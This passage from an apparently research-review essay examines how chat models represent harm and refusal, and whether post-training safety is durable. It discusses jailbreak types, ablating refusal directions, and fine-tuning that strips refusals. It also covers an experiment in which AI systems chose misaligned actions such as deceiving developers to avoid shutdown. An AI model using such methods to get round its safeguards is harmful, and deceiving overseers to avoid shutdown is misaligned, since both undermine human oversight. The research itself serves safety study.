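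The experimenters then calculated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the end of the formatting tokens. On Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1. The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals.

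Directions taken at different tokens could differ for reasons unrelated to their meaning, so Zhao and colleagues also devised a task in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects on the answer. After a request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A harmless request should produce "No", which also expresses refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", as expected if the model now represented the request as harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

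This is good causal evidence that the directions do different things. It is less clear what the refusal direction represents, because it might favour negative answers of any kind. It does seem to control more than whether the model produces particular phrases. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B, the model no longer refused to give bomb-making instructions, but it could still write out a standard refusal when a user asked for that sentence.

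Zhao and colleagues next tested whether models still represent harm when a jailbreak makes them comply. They averaged *s* over all layers at the end of the request and classified the prompt as harmful if the average was positive. The table gives the share of successful jailbreak prompts classified as harmful.

| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
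| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Prompt template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |

Adversarial suffixes suppressed refusal while leaving the representation of harm largely in place. Persuasive rewording often affected that representation too, so jailbreaks don't all act at the same point in the model's processing. After fine-tuning on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, a model began to comply with new harmful requests, but its harmfulness score for them barely changed.

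Zhao and colleagues report similar results for the representations of harm and refusal. Both seem to have survived the fine-tuning while the behaviour changed, so the results don't show that the refusal signal is more fragile than the recognition of harm. The fine-tuning may have altered how later layers respond to both representations.

These experiments support the view that models learn to recognize harm in pretraining, while the link between that recognition and refusing comes largely from chat training. Pretraining also seems to supply much of the ability to write a refusal, given how base models respond to the chat model's direction and that, in Qi and colleagues' experiment, they usually continued a refusal once its first words were in place. Chat training would then mostly strengthen or rebuild the step in between, where recognizing harm produces a refusal signal. That step could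 also take other inputs, possibly including persona.

The word "largely" is necessary because base models already refuse some harmful requests. The claim that models learn to recognize harm before chat training is also an inference, since Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models and left tracing the harmfulness representation through training to future work. Support for it comes from the reading test by Arditi and colleagues and from Tsatsos's finding that base models represent something about harm beyond vocabulary.

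The ablation results from Llama and Gemma count against the simplest form of the composite view. If the base model's direction captured its recognition of harm, and the chat model computed refusal from that direction, ablating it at every layer should have stopped refusal, but it barely changed the refusal rate. Recognition of harm may be spread over several directions, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that the harmfulness direction varies with the category of harm. Alternatively, post-training may have built a new way of recognising harm. One could test these explanations by extracting harmfulness directions for many categories from a base model's activations at the end of the request, then ablating them all from its chat version.

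### Several kinds of refusal

Chat models decline requests for many reasons, though the discussion so far has treated refusal as one behaviour. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The categories included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4–0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals for safety or content reasons formed one cluster, and those for missing information or ability formed another.

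A cosine of 0.5 is less informative here than it looks, because most of the directions used the same pool of harmless requests. Suppose that the mean activations for two categories, m₁ and m₂, and for the harmless pool, b, lie at distance *s* from some common centre, in three perpendicular directions. Then

(m₁ − b)·(m₂ − b) = s², and each difference has length √2·s,

so the cosine is s²/(2s²) = 0.5. The shared harmless pool alone could therefore produce a cosine in the observed range, even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common.

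Steering suggested more overlap between the directions, since adding almost any of the 11 at a suitable strength made the models refuse nearly everything, harmful or not. In Gemma, every direction raised the refusal rate to at least 92% for requests that warranted refusal and at least 93% for benign ones. At such high rates, differences between the directions would be hard to see. But the wording of the refusals did depend on the direction. For example, the direction from requests that treat the model as human led to refusals that emphasised that it isn't human, and the one from incomplete questions led to brief expressions of confusion.

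Ablation gave the clearest sign of separate components. After Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but refusal rates stayed at about 30–50% for incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. On a pooled set of requests the models had originally refused, a direction computed from all the categories stopped 81% of Gemma's refusals, while no direction from a single category stopped more than 14%. Using a sparse autoencoder, they also found a small core of features shared by all the categories, along with many specific to one or a few. They cite other work that points to several directions, including a 2026 paper by Zhang and Sun that separates detecting harm from carrying out a refusal.

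Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used more closely matched prompts. They wrote 213 sets of four requests on the same topic and in the same format. One request was unanswerable, such as a question about someone who doesn't exist, and one was unsafe. Each of these two had a control that differed only slightly and deserved a normal answer. Subtracting the controls gave one direction for refusing out of ignorance and another for refusing on safety grounds.

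In three chat models and versions of them with extra refusal training, the cosine between these directions peaked at 0.70–0.79. Son and colleagues also report that each direction had a component of 0.92–0.95 along the line midway between the two. That is not additional evidence, since for two vectors of length 1 with cosine *c* this component is always

√((1 + c)/2),

which gives 0.92 for c = 0.70 and 0.95 for c = 0.79. Their classifiers provide a separate check. A classifier for refusal in general beat its shuffled-label baseline by about 0.45 AUROC, and one for the type of refusal beat its baseline by only about 0.11.

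Classifiers transferred better from unsafe requests to unanswerable ones than the reverse. Those trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls were 80–86% accurate on unanswerable requests, while those trained on unanswerable requests were 58–63% accurate on unsafe ones, where chance is 50%. This may be partly because the unanswerable requests often named fictional people or things, which a classifier could learn to detect without learning anything about refusal. Son and colleagues propose that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and that upper layers then specify the reason.

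These results make it less likely that refusal has a single origin. When the LLaMA 1 base model claimed to be unable to help, its response resembled a refusal out of ignorance, which it could have learned from ordinary human text. Refusals that cite a safety policy are much rarer in human writing, so they more likely come from chat training or copied chat transcripts. If the two kinds of refusal share a direction, post-training may have linked recognizing harm to an existing mechanism for saying that one can't help.

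Neither Joad and colleagues nor Son and colleagues tested pretrained-only models, so this remains a conjecture. One could test it on Olmo 3 by extracting both directions before midtraining, which introduces instruction data. If the older mechanism exists, taking the early direction for refusing out of ignorance and ablating it in the finished chat model should also reduce that model's safety refusals.

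## Post-training that reorganises what pretraining built

According to the depth premise, post-training leaves the structures from pretraining largely as they were. Whether that is true depends on what post-training does to an existing representation. There are at least four possibilities, which are easiest to see in a single neuron of an MLP. If *x* is the vector in the residual stream, the neuron adds

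σ(x·k) v

to it. The vector *k* determines which inputs activate the neuron, *v* is what it writes, and σ is a function that passes on positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero.

Suppose that pretraining built a neuron that activates when a text turns hostile and makes insults more likely. Post-training could then do any of the following:

1. Change how strongly the neuron is expressed. It activates on the same texts but writes less of *v*.
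2. Route around it. Earlier layers shift *x* so that *x·k* is negative, and the neuron no longer activates, although *k* and *v* are the same as before.
3. Connect it to a new output. Later layers respond differently to *v*, so that a hostile text now leads to an apology.
4. Reorganise the weights that carry the behaviour. Insults come to depend on different weights, or on fewer of them.

The depth premise easily accommodates post-training that changes the strength or routes around the neuron, because both leave the old mechanism intact and a small reversal would restore the old behaviour. A new connection is harder to fit, because it gives an old representation a causal role it did not have at the end of pretraining. Chat training makes such a connection if it links recognising harm to refusing, and the drop in the evil vector's steering effect at DPO is probably another example. If post-training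 reorganises the weights, it alters the older structure itself.

### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

The best-known evidence that post-training bypasses old structures comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small and very old base model. A linear classifier they trained on its last-layer activations recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy. They picked out the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors were most similar to the classifier's direction. Many of these vectors make swear words and insults more likely. Subtracting just one of them at the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations of 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

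DPO on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. All of them, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their values before DPO. The toxic neurons became less active because the earlier layers now shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them.

Many tiny changes can add up to such a shift. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still outputs a small negative number. To use invented values, suppose this number is −0.1 and DPO changes the neuron's output vector by −0.001 along the direction of the shift. The neuron then contributes −0.1 × −0.001 = 0.0001 to the shift. With 4,096 neurons in each layer, more than 70,000 lie below layer 19, where one of the most toxic neurons sits. If each contributed that much, the total would be about 7. Lee and colleagues found that most output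 vectors in the layers just below layer 19 had moved against the shift, as this explanation requires.

Lee and colleagues then made seven of the toxic neurons more sensitive to their inputs, and toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started. The mechanism built in pretraining evidently still worked. They suspect that DPO spread its changes thinly because it penalises departures from the starting model. The fine-tuning that Jain and colleagues studied had no such penalty and produced a localised wrapper, but neither group varied the penalty to test this explanation.

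*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) found that this explanation was incomplete. Setting only the toxic neurons in several pretrained models to their post-DPO activity reproduced 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the effect must therefore have come from elsewhere in the network. The experiment with seven neurons shows that toxic neurons can bring toxicity back, but not that DPO worked mainly by quieting them.

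### Harmful answers that depend on fewer weights

The best evidence that post-training reorganises older structures comes from Orgad and colleagues, who greatly reduced harmful answers by deleting a tiny share of a model's weights. To find these weights, they estimated how much each one helps the model write a given harmful answer. If *L* is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, setting a weight *W* to zero raises *L* by roughly

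−W · ∂L/∂W.

For a weight of 0.2 and a derivative of −3, the estimate is 0.6, so removing that weight would make the answer less probable. They averaged the estimates over several hundred harmful answers and selected the weights with the highest averages, excluding any that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

The formula treats each weight separately and is accurate only for small changes, so the main evidence is how the model behaves after the deletion. Deleting random weights of similar size in the same parts of the network had almost no effect. Deleting the weights ranked next reduced harmful answers, but less than deleting the top-ranked ones did. The weights for different kinds of harm overlapped substantially, which fits the finding that deleting those for malware also reduces hate speech. The harm weights had almost no overlap with the weights for trivia questions.

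Orgad and colleagues call harmful generation separable if one can reduce it a lot while losing little accuracy on trivia questions. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how readily the model complies and how specific its answer is. They started each answer with a harmful opening and allowed trivia accuracy to fall by at most five percentage points. Under these conditions, deleting weights reduced the harmfulness score by 47.5% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and by 92.2% in its chat version.

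The difference between base and chat versions was much smaller for Qwen2.5, with reductions of 93.5% and 96.3% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Orgad and colleagues think the Qwen pretraining data already included alignment-related material, because the base models often refused harmful requests. If so, the content of the training data may matter more than the stage at which it is used.

The checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B show the timing in more detail. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved with a loss of at most ten percentage points on trivia questions, again with a harmful opening in place. For the last column, the experimenters also ablated refusal, but only in the post-trained models. The refusal rates count answers that only add a warning as refusals.

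| Checkpoint | Reduction in harmfulness | Refusal rate before and after deletion | Reduction with refusal ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | 33% → 8% | not tested |
| Midtraining | 54.7% | 45% → 13% | not tested |
| Long-context extension | 77.6% | 50% → 50% | not tested |
| SFT | 82.4% | 46% → 96% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 79% → 99% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 87% → 98% | 95.6% |

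After SFT, deleting the weights seems to have worked mainly by making the model refuse. When the model was prevented from refusing, the deletion lowered the harmfulness score only from 0.60 to about 0.37. After DPO, the score fell from 0.64 to about 0.04. Orgad and colleagues conclude that alignment training first installs refusal and then concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in a small set of weights, an effect they call compression. Reinforcement learning added little, as one would expect, since its data had no safety category.

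This is probably the strongest counterexample to the depth premise. Pretraining built the ability to write harmful answers, and a later stage seems to have changed which weights that ability depends on. The change also goes beyond refusal, which people making the argument usually treat as all of safety training.

The timing is less certain than the jump between SFT and DPO suggests. At the long-context checkpoint, deleting weights reduced harmfulness by 77.6% while the refusal rate stayed at 50%, so the reduction doesn't seem to come from extra refusals. Some separability beyond refusal may therefore have existed before SFT. Testing this would require ablating refusal in the earlier checkpoints too. If separability were high before SFT and low after it, the two-step account would need revising.

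Orgad and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate alignment from additional training of any kind. Their best control is the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, which had no explicit safety training. With refusal ablated and the same ten-point limit, its harmfulness fell by only 39.7%, so instruction tuning alone doesn't seem to be enough. But Mistral differs from Olmo in many other ways, and because DPO always came after SFT in the Olmo sequence, more SFT on safety data might have had the same effect as DPO. The deleted weights are also not the whole mechanism, so the rest of it may have changed little.

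Post-training doesn't seem to reorganise everything. Factual knowledge was not separable even in the chat models. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights most important for trivia answers, harmful answers got worse roughly in step with factual accuracy. Facts also seem to stay in the same places. Du and colleagues copied activations to map which layers and tokens most affected whether Llama 3.1 8B judged a statement true. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and Instruct versions correlated at 0.98 to 0.998. The team had set the lower half of the values to zero, which hides small differences, but the main locations clearly stayed the same.

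### A narrow gate and a widespread ability

Orgad and colleagues also give evidence for the opposing view. They write that safety training is fragile because "it builds and calibrates a refusal gate without modifying the underlying capabilities". This seems to conflict with their claim that alignment reshapes the model internally. Both can be true if "capabilities" refers to what the model can do and "reshapes" refers to which weights it uses to do it. A chat model whose refusal has been removed can still write harmful answers, but it depends on a small set of weights to do so, more than its base model does.

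If refusal is a gate, it should occupy only a few layers. Orgad and colleagues tested this in three chat models by deleting the relevant weights from one band of consecutive layers at a time. For refusal, deleting them from a band of five to seven layers (11–16% of the model) had the same effect as deleting them throughout the network. These bands lay between about one third and three quarters of the way through the network.

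Harmful generation was much more spread out across the layers. In the two Qwen models, deleting the weights in any one band covering half the layers was not enough. In Llama, a band of 16 of the 32 layers was enough, but the best band of eight only lowered the harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.61. Deleting the weights in every layer lowered it to 0.35.

The contrast may partly reflect how the experimenters chose which weights to delete. For refusal, they used an older method that removes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own. If those weights are spread evenly over the layers, a band with 16% of the layers loses about 400 times as many weights as their own method would delete in the whole network. A fairer comparison would delete the same number of weights for both behaviours. Even so, refusal is not uniformly distributed, since other bands of similar width did not always work.

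Refusal and harmful generation also partly overlap. Deleting the harmful-generation weights raised Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless personal-finance questions from 2.3% to 70.1%. Some of these weights evidently help the model answer questions close to those it has learned to refuse. The abstract of the conference version, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, also uses compression to explain emergent misalignment. In the longer version, however, deleting these weights only occasionally affected emergent misalignment.

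The layer results count against the simplest form of the depth premise in two ways. First, the gate lies well inside the network, many layers before the output, so refusal is not a thin final filter. Second, DPO, a late stage of training, seems to have reorganised the widely distributed part, which counts as deep if "deep" means spread through much of the network.

### Whether the findings conflict

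Lee and colleagues found that DPO left the toxic neurons almost unchanged, and Orgad and colleagues found that harmful answers depended on different or fewer weights after alignment. Both findings can be true because the first concerns the values of weights before and after training, while the second concerns what happens when weights are deleted. The effect of deleting a weight can change a great deal even if its value doesn't.

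Suppose that a harmful answer depends on the sum

y = w₁a + w₂b,

where *a* and *b* are the activities of two older features and all four numbers are 1. Then *y* is 2, and deleting *w₁* halves it. Now suppose that post-training changes the earlier layers so that *b* falls to 0. The sum is 1, and deleting *w₁* removes all of it. The behaviour has become entirely dependent on *w₁*, although neither *w₁* nor *w₂* has changed.

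If post-training bypasses most of the weights that support a behaviour, the behaviour will depend more on the rest. Many small shifts like those Lee and colleagues observed could therefore produce the concentration that Orgad and colleagues measured. The older weights would then still exist, as the depth premise predicts, but their causal importance would be very different from what it was at the end of pretraining.

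One could test this on the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 by first checking whether the weights that matter for harmful answers moved more during DPO than comparable weights did. One could then return only the other weights to their SFT values. If harmful generation stopped being separable, the change would have come from those other weights.

The studies may also have examined different processes. Toxicity in GPT-2 is mostly a matter of word choice, whereas a harmful answer has to be specific and useful. The difference in model size may matter too. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, harmful generation was not separable at 1.5 billion parameters, was separable at 7 billion with a noticeable loss of other abilities, and was most separable at 14 and 32 billion. GPT-2 medium is several times smaller than the smallest of these, so it may be too small for this kind of reorganisation.

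### Features that seem to appear only after chat training

Both studies looked at a behaviour that the experimenters had chosen in advance. Another approach, called model diffing, compares a model before and after fine-tuning to find whatever has changed. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a tool for this in a note that they describe as preliminary. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. On a given text, feature *j* has a single activity *fⱼ*, but it has a separate vector *d* in each model. Leaving out a constant term, the crosscoder approximates the activations as

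h(base) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

h(chat) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat).

If a feature's vector has almost no length in the base model, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. The usual score for this is

Δ = ½ · [1 + (|d(chat)| − |d(base)|) / max(|d(chat)|, |d(base)|)],

which is 0 for a feature found only in the base model, 0.5 for one equally strong in both and 1 for one found only in the chat model. Lengths of 2 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model give 0.95, and researchers count anything above 0.9 as chat-only.

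Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that early counts of chat-only features were too high. The original crosscoder training method penalises the length of every vector, which can make a shared feature look new. Suppose a feature with an activity of 1 is weakly present in the base model, with a length of 0.1. Representing it would reduce the squared error by 0.1² = 0.01, but a penalty of 0.2 per unit of length would add 0.02 to the loss. The crosscoder therefore sets the base vector to zero, although the base model has the feature.

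The other error arises when the crosscoder represents one concept through different features in the two models. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features whose vectors pointed in exactly the same direction. To detect both errors, they measured how well a multiple of each chat-only vector could explain the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features that the original method had found in Gemma 2 2B failed this test. A crosscoder that keeps only the most active features, without penalising vector length, largely avoided the problem.

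This correction supports the view that post-training mostly reuses older features, but some new features remain. With the improved method, most chat-only features passed the test, and many had a clear meaning. Some activated on requests for harmful instructions or on stereotypes, and others activated when a user stated something false or asked the model about its own feelings. Several separate features concerned refusal, which fits the evidence that refusal has more than one component.

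Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect behaviour. They added the chat model's version of some features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how close the predictions came to the normal chat model's. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-scoring features closed 50% of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6%. All the crosscoder's features together closed 78% of the gap over those tokens and 59% over whole answers, so they do not capture a good deal of what chat training changed, especially later in the answer.

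Even a genuine chat-only feature may not be a new representation. Minder and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an older one that now activates on different texts, because a crosscoder gives each feature the same activity in both models. If the base model used a feature for threats in fiction and the chat model used it for harmful requests, the crosscoder might well list the second use as chat-only, although the concept was old and only its connection to harmful requests was new.

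Results on the formatting tokens make this explanation plausible. About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Using the chat model's activations at only those tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, restored the chat model's predictions about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Chat training may therefore change the model largely by gathering older information at these tokens and using it there for new purposes. These results come mainly from the middle layer of one small model, though, and the balance between old and new features could differ in larger models.

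Newer methods try to isolate the differences more cleanly. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active very often and to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model and others for both, and reports better results than with a standard crosscoder. But reserving a feature for the chat model doesn't prove that the base model lacks it, so the check that Minder and colleagues devised is still useful.

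What happened to existing features matters more for the depth premise. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the autoencoder as well to track how each existing feature changes. Applying this method to every stage of Olmo 3 could help show whether the refusal features that appear at SFT or DPO developed from pretraining features, and whether those earlier features concerned harm, inability or character.

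## What lasts when the same content is taught earlier or later

The depth premise looks strongest as a claim about durability, or how much of a learned effect survives further training. Training on a hundred harmful examples can undo a chat model's refusals, while much of what it learned in pretraining survives all of post-training. But refusal and persona differ in more than the stage at which a model learns them. Persona has far more training data behind it, and developers often teach refusal with a different method and a much lower learning rate. The further training usually differs too, because people who want to remove refusals train the model directly against them.

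Suppose a persona direction keeps 80% of its effect after further training, while a refusal direction keeps 30% after the same training. Had the model learned refusal in pretraining, refusal would have kept 80% if the stage explains the whole gap, but still 30% if the content does. Comparing the two directions in ordinary chat models can't show which explanation is right, because these models mostly learn persona early and refusal late.

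A clean experiment would teach two models the same content at different stages, with the same number of tokens and the same training method, and then give both identical further training. In each of the closest existing experiments, at least one factor besides the stage also differs.

### Safety data in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data on harmful subjects for models with 1.7 billion parameters. They used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages so that the pages explained the risks. It also turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then turned those dialogues into articles on the ethics of the request. After pretraining, the researchers instruction-tuned all the models on data that included refusals, and the models then complied with almost no harmful requests. They next fine-tuned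 the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with no safety data. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterward.

| Pretraining data | Compliance after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with ethics articles | 20.0% |

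Adding refusal dialogues to pretraining lowered compliance by 8.5 percentage points, so refusal can become more durable when a model is also trained on it early. But every model was trained on refusals later, so the models with early safety data had more safety data in total. The same dialogues might have helped as much if the researchers had added them to instruction tuning instead.

Maini and colleagues varied the training stage at which models first saw a warning marker, inserted at random points in harmful text. When the finished model wrote an answer, a search procedure compared several continuations at each step and discarded the half most likely to produce the marker next. After math fine-tuning, a model that had seen the markers in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for a model with ordinary pretraining that had seen them only in instruction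 tuning.

This gap probably overstates the effect of the training stage. The first model was trained with markers in both stages, and it seems to have been trained on the rewritten pages, dialogues and articles as well, since the complete method also gave 8%. If so, it is fairer to compare how much the markers lowered compliance in each case. Late markers lowered it from 38.8% to about 30%, a relative fall of 23%, while early markers lowered it from 20.0% to about 8%, a relative fall of 60%. Early markers still had the larger effect, but they also appeared in far more text.

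### Starting the safety data later

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the interventions began, keeping the safety data and model size the same. They trained three models on only safe text for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of 600 billion tokens, then on a mixture that included the rewritten pages and refusals. They trained a fourth on only safe text throughout. All four then had the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and one pass of fine-tuning on GSM8K.

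The model that started at 0% was the safest after the math fine-tuning when the researchers used the marker-based search, as expected if earlier content always lasts longer. With ordinary sampling, they report that starting after about 20% worked best. They describe this result inconsistently, favouring 20–60% in the abstract and 0% or 20% in the caption to the relevant chart, so the exact order is uncertain.

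A later start also means less safety data. The model that started at 60% was trained on 240 billion tokens of the mixture, compared with 600 billion for the one that started at the beginning. Sam and colleagues reply that safety didn't rise steadily with the amount, so timing must matter as well. Their result shows that more safety data isn't always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best. Giving each model the same number of safety tokens, in windows at different points in training, would separate the effect of timing from that of amount.

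The experiment also included classifiers, which separated safe text from harmful text more cleanly when the safety data was introduced earlier, especially if the data included markers. But introducing it earliest did not clearly produce the most durable behaviour under ordinary sampling. Early teaching can evidently sharpen a model's representation of harm without making its safe behaviour last correspondingly longer.

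### The same documents at three points

The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* come closest to holding content fixed. The researchers wrote synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave either well or badly, then added these documents to the models' training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. Some were trained on such documents throughout. Two other groups were trained on the same 500 million tokens of documents, one only during midtraining and the other only during an extra billion tokens of training afterwards.

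The researchers described scenarios to the models and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers to avoid a shutdown. They tested the base models, gave them all the same post-training (about 4 billion tokens of SFT, then DPO on about 260,000 pairs), and tested them again. The table uses the results for prompts that tell the model it is an AI. The last column compares each model, before and after post-training, with the one that had no added documents.

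| Added documents | Tokens of documents | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, after post-training | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Good behaviour, midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| Good behaviour, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |
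| Bad behaviour, throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.8% | reversed |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 46.8% | 26% |
| Bad behaviour, after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 47.5% | 23% |

For good behaviour, the documents spread throughout training kept the largest share of their effect, as the depth premise predicts. But there were eleven times as many of them, and their final rate of misaligned choices was only two points lower than that of the documents added latest in training. On questions about scenarios the documents had not covered, the gap was about four points.

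Midtraining and the final stage after it used the same number of these documents, and the ones taught in the final stage lasted slightly better. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stage, because the documents made up half of the text in the final stage but only about 1% in midtraining. The higher concentration might explain why the later documents lasted better.

The results for bad behaviour fit the depth premise less well. The model trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems throughout pretraining ended up choosing the misaligned action less often than the model trained without them. Documents added late still raised the rate after post-training. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. However, the early-exposure model's rate had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, for reasons they can't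 explain, and they trained only one model per condition.

All of these documents came before SFT, so the experiment compares earlier and later parts of base-model training. It doesn't test the effect of putting the same documents into post-training.

### Leaving content out of pretraining

The most durable effect of changing the pretraining data came from removing material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models still scored low on questions about related but fairly harmless biology after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topic. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with existing post-training safeguards. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations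 on a chosen topic, but quickly stopped working even after fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text.

This is strong evidence that suppressing knowledge is less durable than never teaching it. It is only indirect evidence about stages, since the circuit-breaking models had knowledge to recover and the filtered models did not. The fine-tuning can also be seen as an attempt to teach late what pretraining normally teaches early, and it largely failed. But the filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 42 billion tokens if they were of average length. That is nearly 140 times as many tokens as the fine-tuning supplied, although much of the removed text was probably ordinary biology.

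The result also may not extend to dispositions such as refusal. O'Brien and colleagues retested filtered models from Maini and colleagues and found that they did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Maini and colleagues had found that models trained only on the safest text complied with harmful requests more often. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can withhold, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or to try to comply with a harmful request. Refusing a request and playing a malicious character are both dispositions, so the result about scientific facts concerns a different kind of content from the one in dispute.

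### The theory of a pull back to pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a theoretical reason to expect models to return to their pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity. They start from the link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next token probability p, one can encode that token in about

−log₂ p bits,

so text that the model predicts well has a short code. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and training on a mixture of datasets favours the largest.

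Their main theorem concerns a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a still smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). As D₃ grows, the model's fit to both older datasets worsens, and

rate of worsening on D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of worsening on D₁,

up to a constant factor, where |D| is the size of a dataset. Olmo 3's pretraining set has about 1,700 times as many tokens as its SFT set of direct answers. A little further fine-tuning should therefore damage the fit to those answers roughly 1,700 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the stiffer spring stretches less under the same force.

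The proof assumes that the datasets have distinct, independent distributions. It also assumes that the model learns the probabilities of possible texts perfectly up to a certain length, which grows with the model's size, and learns nothing beyond that length. Finally, it assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, with a few very common responses and many rare ones. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption their main theoretical limitation.

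Whether the size of a dataset matters depends on the details of the model, and in a simpler model it makes no difference. Suppose a model only memorises how often each response occurs, and that D₁ has 1,000 responses and D₂ has 10, all different. Adding one new response lowers the probability of every old response from 1/1,010 to 1/1,011, so the code for each gets 0.0014 bits longer, whether it came from D₁ or D₂.

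A bigger problem for the depth premise is that the theorem treats the model as if it had trained on all three datasets together, in no particular order. In the theorem, durability therefore depends on the amount of data and not on the training stage. It predicts that a small dataset will be fragile even if the model trained on it at the start of pretraining, and that a large enough post-training dataset will be durable.

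Ji and colleagues also looked for elasticity in experiments. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets and saved a copy after each third of the training. They then trained earlier copies on answers from later ones (forward) and later copies on answers from earlier ones (backward). The training loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. But the two losses measure fit to different texts, and answers from a less trained copy may simply be easier to predict. In that case, the result would not show that models resist moving forward.

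In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers became unsafe faster and ended up less safe. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. This fits the idea that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, but unsafe answers also teach unsafe behaviour directly, and larger models may learn any new behaviour faster. Fine-tuning on neutral data would better test whether a model returns to its pretrained behaviour without being taught it.

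*Alignment Pretraining* reports such a test, with 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept the rates of misaligned choices they had at the end of post-training rather than returning to their base-model rates. Maini and colleagues, by contrast, saw safety deteriorate after fine-tuning on math. The results may differ because refusing harmful requests and choosing aligned actions in a scenario are not equally durable, or because the two kinds of fine-tuning disturbed different things.

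### Late behaviours that last and early ones that fade

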